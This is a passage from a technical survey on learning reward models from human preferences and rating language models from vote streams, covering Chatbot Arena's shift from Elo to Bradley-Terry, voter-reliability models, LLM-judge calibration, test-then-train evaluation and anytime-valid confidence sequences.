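This difference affects which pair the system selects. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another has a gap of 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The query rule of Li and colleagues picks the first pair because its gap is more uncertain. The ensemble rule picks the second because its choice probability has a standard deviation of about 0.12, compared with only about 0.01 for the first. The ensemble rule therefore avoids the nearly certain comparisons that introduce $\kappa$ into the active-query theory.

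The heads can also adapt when the features change, because they continue to train on new choices. But no theorem like those for confidence sets guarantees what the disagreement among the 100 heads means. The heads share one network, so they can all be wrong in the same way if it misses an important feature. Even if they were perfect random draws from the right distribution, a variance calculated from 100 heads would have a standard error of about 14%. That is accurate enough to choose informative pairs, but not to certify that a response is safe to rely on.

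### A Bayesian reward model that learns from its prompt

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, avoid updating the weights at all. After its initial training, their reward model, ICRM, receives examples of a person's choices in its prompt and uses them to judge a new pair. It gives each response a score $u$ and a confidence value $c$. Together these define a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability, with mean and concentration

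$$\mu=\sigma(u-u'),\qquad \tau=1+\ln(1+e^{c})+\ln(1+e^{c'}).$$

The mean is the usual Bradley-Terry prediction. A larger $\tau$ means a narrower distribution. Training favours a high probability for the observed choice but penalizes distance from a uniform distribution, and the penalty weakens as the number of examples $N$ grows. If the penalty weight is $1/N$, the best values for a single training pair are

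$$\mu^*=\frac{N+1}{N+2},\qquad \tau^*=N+2 .$$

With one example, the target prediction is 67%, and with 16 it is 94%. The penalty therefore keeps the model's predictions from approaching certainty too closely. But the target depends only on the number of examples, not on their relevance to the new pair, so it measures missing information less directly than the curvature matrix or the heads do.

ICRM's accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as the number of example comparisons in its prompt increased. The model must process these examples again each time it scores a response, and training used at most 16 of them, so the method suits adapting to one person's preferences better than learning from a long stream. It also requires storing the comparisons. However, new preferences can't overwrite old ones in the weights, and removing a comparison from the prompt removes its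 influence completely.

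## Rating language models and testing reward models on streams of votes

Public leaderboards rank language models by users' votes, which arrive one comparison at a time. Chatbot Arena, the best-known of these sites, started with Elo ratings, a one-pass method that updates after each vote, but gave them up within a year because it had few ratings to estimate and no need to discard votes. One-pass methods are more clearly useful for testing reward models. If a model predicts each vote before learning from it, its predictions can be scored fairly without a separate test set.

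### Chatbot Arena's change of method

The research group LMSYS announced the site in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) in May 2023, with Elo ratings from about a week of votes. The ratings varied considerably, and LMSYS looked for a value of $K$ that would keep them stable but still let new models rise quickly. It eventually shuffled the votes into 1,000 orders and ran Elo on each. This gave stable scores but required the full history of votes, so the method was no longer one-pass. The confidence intervals were also too wide, because they showed how much a single run of Elo could vary.

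In December 2023, with over 130,000 votes, LMSYS switched to a full refit of the Bradley-Terry model. It pointed out that it had every past vote, unlike a chess federation that needs a decentralized method, and that most language models don't change. The old and new methods gave very similar average ratings. The main improvement was wider confidence intervals for new models with few votes.

Because of the assumption that models stay fixed, LMSYS stopped pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. The March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152. Users might have preferred the older version, but the gap could also have come from changes in their prompts and the competing models over the summer. LMSYS therefore brought the March version back, and it still did well in 1,000 new votes.

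### How the leaderboard works in 2026

The company Arena, formerly LMArena, now runs the site. Arena says in its *FAQ* that it uses the Bradley-Terry model because it is well proven, efficient to fit and easy to extend. Arena counts only votes cast before the site reveals the language models' names.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes several filters. They remove votes from users with anomalous voting patterns, conversations in which users try to identify the models, and surplus copies of very common prompts. The fit then uses

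$$P(\text{A beats B})=\sigma(\theta_A-\theta_B+c^\top\gamma),$$

where $c$ describes the circumstances of the vote and $\gamma$ holds weights learned along with the ratings. In May 2026, for example, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. These votes favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a feature for each bias so that the fit could separate it from the ratings.

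Arena also gives common match-ups less weight. This reduces how much its sampling choices affect the scores, but it widens the confidence intervals.

Until July 2025, Arena computed those intervals by resampling the votes and refitting many times. It now uses a large-sample formula that needs only one fit. LMArena reports that its open-source package, Arena-Rank, is more than 30 times faster than the old code, partly because of this change.

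Arena also uses the intervals to calculate a rank spread for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. These spreads can be large. In one category of LMArena's *Text Arena* in December 2025, the top model had a score of 1503 ± 47 from 179 votes and a rank spread from 1 to 38.

### Why a refit suits a leaderboard

That category had 178 models. Without the extra features, a Bradley-Terry fit needs only the number of times each model has beaten each other model, which is 31,506 counts. The curvature matrix $H$ for a second-order one-pass update would have 31,684 entries, so the update would save no memory. The time for each pass of the solver depends on the number of pairs of models, not the number of votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) fitted a single set of ratings to 1,795,852 Arena votes.

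If the models don't change, the order of the votes shouldn't affect the ranking. *SciArena* (2025), a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, uses a refit instead of Elo because Elo ratings depend on that order.

Stored votes also let the operator recalculate ratings under new rules. In October 2025, Arena narrowed its definition of a coding prompt and applied the new definition to old votes. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards. Neither change would have been possible with a one-pass rating.

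Some evidence favours one-pass ratings. Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues compared rating systems in *Ranking Unraveled* and found Glicko the most consistent, especially when some models had many more comparisons than others, according to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). Bradley-Terry ratings could make a new model look too strong. But Glicko starts with a prior on each model's rating, which restrains extreme ratings based on a few comparisons. A refit with a penalty on large scores does something similar, so the result doesn't establish that discarding the votes helps.

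### When one-pass ratings are still useful

A company can change a hosted model without notice. Suppose such a change improves a model with 10,000 votes by 100 points, and the model always faces closely matched opponents with stable ratings. After another 1,000 votes, a full refit raises its rating by only about 9 points. Elo with $K=4$ raises it by 50 points in about 120 votes and by nearly the full 100 in 1,000. *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences, takes this value of $K$ from Chatbot Arena and reports Elo alongside Bradley-Terry ratings.

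Elo's faster response makes its ratings noisier. Their long-run standard deviation here is about 19 points, whereas a refit to 10,000 votes has a standard error of about 3.5. An operator who has kept the votes could instead refit to the latest 1,000, with a standard error of about 11 points. Elo is therefore most useful when the operator can't keep the votes or needs new ratings immediately.

Elo suits live matchmaking because each game changes only the participants' ratings, and the system can use the new ratings at once to choose the next opponents. Matchmaking may also involve far more ratings than a model leaderboard. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes an online version of Arena's score. RedTeam Arena uses it to rate human players and target phrases as well as models.

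### Voters who differ in reliability

The standard fit treats all voters alike. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, instead estimate an ability $a_k$ for each voter $k$:

$$P(i\succ j\mid k)=\sigma\big(a_k(\theta_i-\theta_j)\big).$$

A voter with a high ability usually agrees with the overall ranking, one with an ability of zero votes at random, and one with a negative ability tends to choose the weaker model. Reversing the signs of all the ratings and abilities doesn't change any of the probabilities. In one test without a constraint, five random starts produced one ranking twice and its reverse three times. Liu and colleagues therefore require the abilities to add up to 1, which assumes that most people vote responsibly.

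The test of am-ELO used 4,321 votes by 42 people on 20 models. The mean squared prediction error was 0.1238 for Elo averaged over 1,000 shuffles, 0.1234 for a maximum-likelihood refit and 0.1208 for am-ELO, each with a spread of about 0.003. The refit gave reproducible ratings but predicted hardly better than averaged Elo, and modelling the voters, as am-ELO does, improved predictions only a little.

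The benefit was larger when Liu and colleagues corrupted some people's votes. For three of the four kinds of corruption, am-ELO's rankings were about 30% as inconsistent as those of the other methods. It also identified the people whose votes were corrupted with an F1 score of 90% to 95%, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

The method needs people who vote often. Liu and colleagues started with a dataset of 33,000 conversations and kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left about 13% of the data. The method also benefits from stored votes, because a refit can reduce the weight of someone's early votes once later votes show that the person is unreliable.

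### Conformal Elo: ratings without new human votes

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, use a language model as a judge to estimate the rating people would give a new model. They tested eight judges on 55 models from the Arena, with about 25,000 comparisons per judge. Each judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the average difference in grades gave a score $s$.

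Converting each difference $s$ into a win, loss or tie put the models in nearly the right order but exaggerated the gaps between them, and the ratings differed from the human ones by 45.9 points on average. Kargi and Salinas replaced this outcome with the probability $\sigma(\beta s)$, choosing $\beta$ to match human votes on the other models. For the judge DeepSeek-V3.2, $\beta$ was 0.36, so a lead of 1 point in the judge's scores counted as a 59% chance of winning and a lead of 4 as 81%. The average error in the ratings fell to 17.9 points, and the order of the models barely changed.

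They then added an interval using conformal prediction, which sets the margin for a new estimate from past errors. For each model in a calibration group, they divided the error in its rating by the rating's standard error. With 27 calibration models and a target of 90%, the 26th smallest ratio is the multiplier $\hat q$. The new model's interval is its estimated rating plus or minus $\hat q$ standard errors.

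The median interval was between 74 and 143 points wide, depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 points using wins and losses. The narrower intervals contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time. The guarantee requires new models to be like the calibration models, but it doesn't require errors to be normally distributed. It also holds only on average over models, so coverage could be poor for a particular company's models.

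### Testing a reward model before each update

A stream of human choices can test a reward model as well as train it. *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) describes the procedure, known as test-then-train or prequential evaluation. The model predicts the next choice, the tester records the error once the answer arrives, and only then does the model learn from it. After $t$ comparisons, the score is

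$$\bar\ell_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_i(\theta_i),$$

where $\ell_i(\theta_i)$ is the log loss on comparison $i$ and $\theta_i$ depends only on earlier comparisons.

The score is fair because the model predicts a probability before the person chooses. The loss recorded at each step is an unbiased estimate of the model's expected loss on that comparison, even if the system used past votes to select the pair. Every comparison can therefore be used to test the model and then to train it, so none has to be set aside.

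Suppose a model has one feature, politeness, and the first response in each pair is always one unit more polite than the second. The model starts with a weight of zero and uses the second-order update with $\lambda=\eta=1$.

| Comparison | Predicted chance for the first response | Person's choice | Log loss | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | First | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 59.9% | First | 0.513 | 0.603 |
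| 3 | 66.2% | Second | 1.084 | 0.763 |
| 4 | 56.9% | First | 0.563 | 0.713 |
| 5 | 62.2% | First | 0.474 | 0.666 |

After the fifth update, the model gives the first response a 66.2% chance. Scoring the same five comparisons with these final weights would give an average loss of 0.547, which is too favourable because the weights have already been updated on those comparisons.

The running average has the opposite problem when the goal is to measure the final model, because it includes the poor predictions from early in training, as Haug et al. (2022) note in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*. A sliding window or a fading factor reduces their influence. *Online Learning With Adaptive Rebalancing in Nonstationary Environments* (2020) uses a fading factor of 0.99, which halves the weight of a loss after about 69 further comparisons.

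Three practical details can make the test misleading. If votes arrive late, the system must save its original prediction rather than make a new one after further training. If several comparisons contain the same response, the model should predict all of them before learning from any, or the later ones won't be entirely new to it. If the system selects unusual pairs, the score measures performance on those pairs, which may differ from performance on ordinary ones.

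### What accuracy misses

Suppose three reward models pick the same winner in every pair and are right 75% of the time. One always gives its pick a 60% chance, another 75% and the third 99%. They have the same accuracy, but their average log losses are 0.612, 0.562 and 1.159. The third model does worse than guessing 50% every time, which gives 0.693, because log loss penalizes confident errors heavily.

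Overconfidence also affects the one-pass update. The third model would record only about a nineteenth of the curvature that each comparison provides.

A calibration check groups similar predictions and compares them with the actual outcomes. Among pairs where the predicted winner was given a 70% chance, it should win about 70% of the time. For one of Kargi and Salinas's judges, the average discrepancy was 14 percentage points when they converted raw scores directly into probabilities, and 3 points after they fitted $\beta$. Measuring accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which answer is predicted to win.

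If the two responses appear in random order, a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Log loss penalizes both poor calibration and failure to distinguish easy choices from close ones. Its lowest possible value depends on how much people disagree, so testers should compare models on the same votes.

### Intervals that remain valid after every vote

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if someone calculates it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each further look at the data raises the chance of seeing a misleading result at some point, and someone who stops when the result looks decisive is especially likely to stop on a misleading one.

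Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranking 200 times. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the rates were 3.3% and 3.6%. Repeated checking is relevant to Arena, which says in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* that it collects at least 1,000 votes and waits until a model's rating "stabilizes" before listing it. The sample size therefore depends on the results, although the policy doesn't favour high ratings over low ones.

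The fair-game argument behind GLB-OMD's confidence set solves this problem. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets a fifth of their money on model A in every comparison with model B. If the models are equally good, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. One can therefore check the total after every vote and declare A better as soon as it reaches 20. If A wins 60% of the time, this takes about 150 votes on average.

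To get an interval for A's win rate, one runs such bets against every possible value and keeps the values against which no gambler has reached the limit. With probability at least 95%, the interval contains the true win rate at all times. It is wider than an ordinary interval at any one sample size. Khosravi and Huo apply the same principle to models tested on shared questions, and their method produced a false claim in 1.6% of the simulated runs.

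The idea also works with test-then-train log loss. Suppose two reward models, A and B, predict every choice in advance. Define

$$W_t=\exp\big(\text{total log loss of A}-\text{total log loss of B}\big).$$

If A's probabilities are correct, $W_t$ behaves like the gambler's money, so a tester can reject them whenever B's total loss falls 3.0 below A's, since $e^{3.0}$ is about 20. The test remains valid if both models keep learning. Rejection shows that at least one of A's probabilities was wrong, but not that B will predict better in future. In the five-comparison example, the model's total loss is only 0.14 below that of constant 50% predictions, which is too little to rule out random choices.

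A leaderboard involves many comparisons, so the chance of error has to be limited across all of them together. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (Gu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate test on the pairwise votes for each ordered pair of models and divides the allowed error among the tests. With 178 models, the gambler's money would have to reach about 630,000 units, instead of 20 for a single test. If one model wins 60% of its direct comparisons with another, that takes about 660 votes instead of 150.
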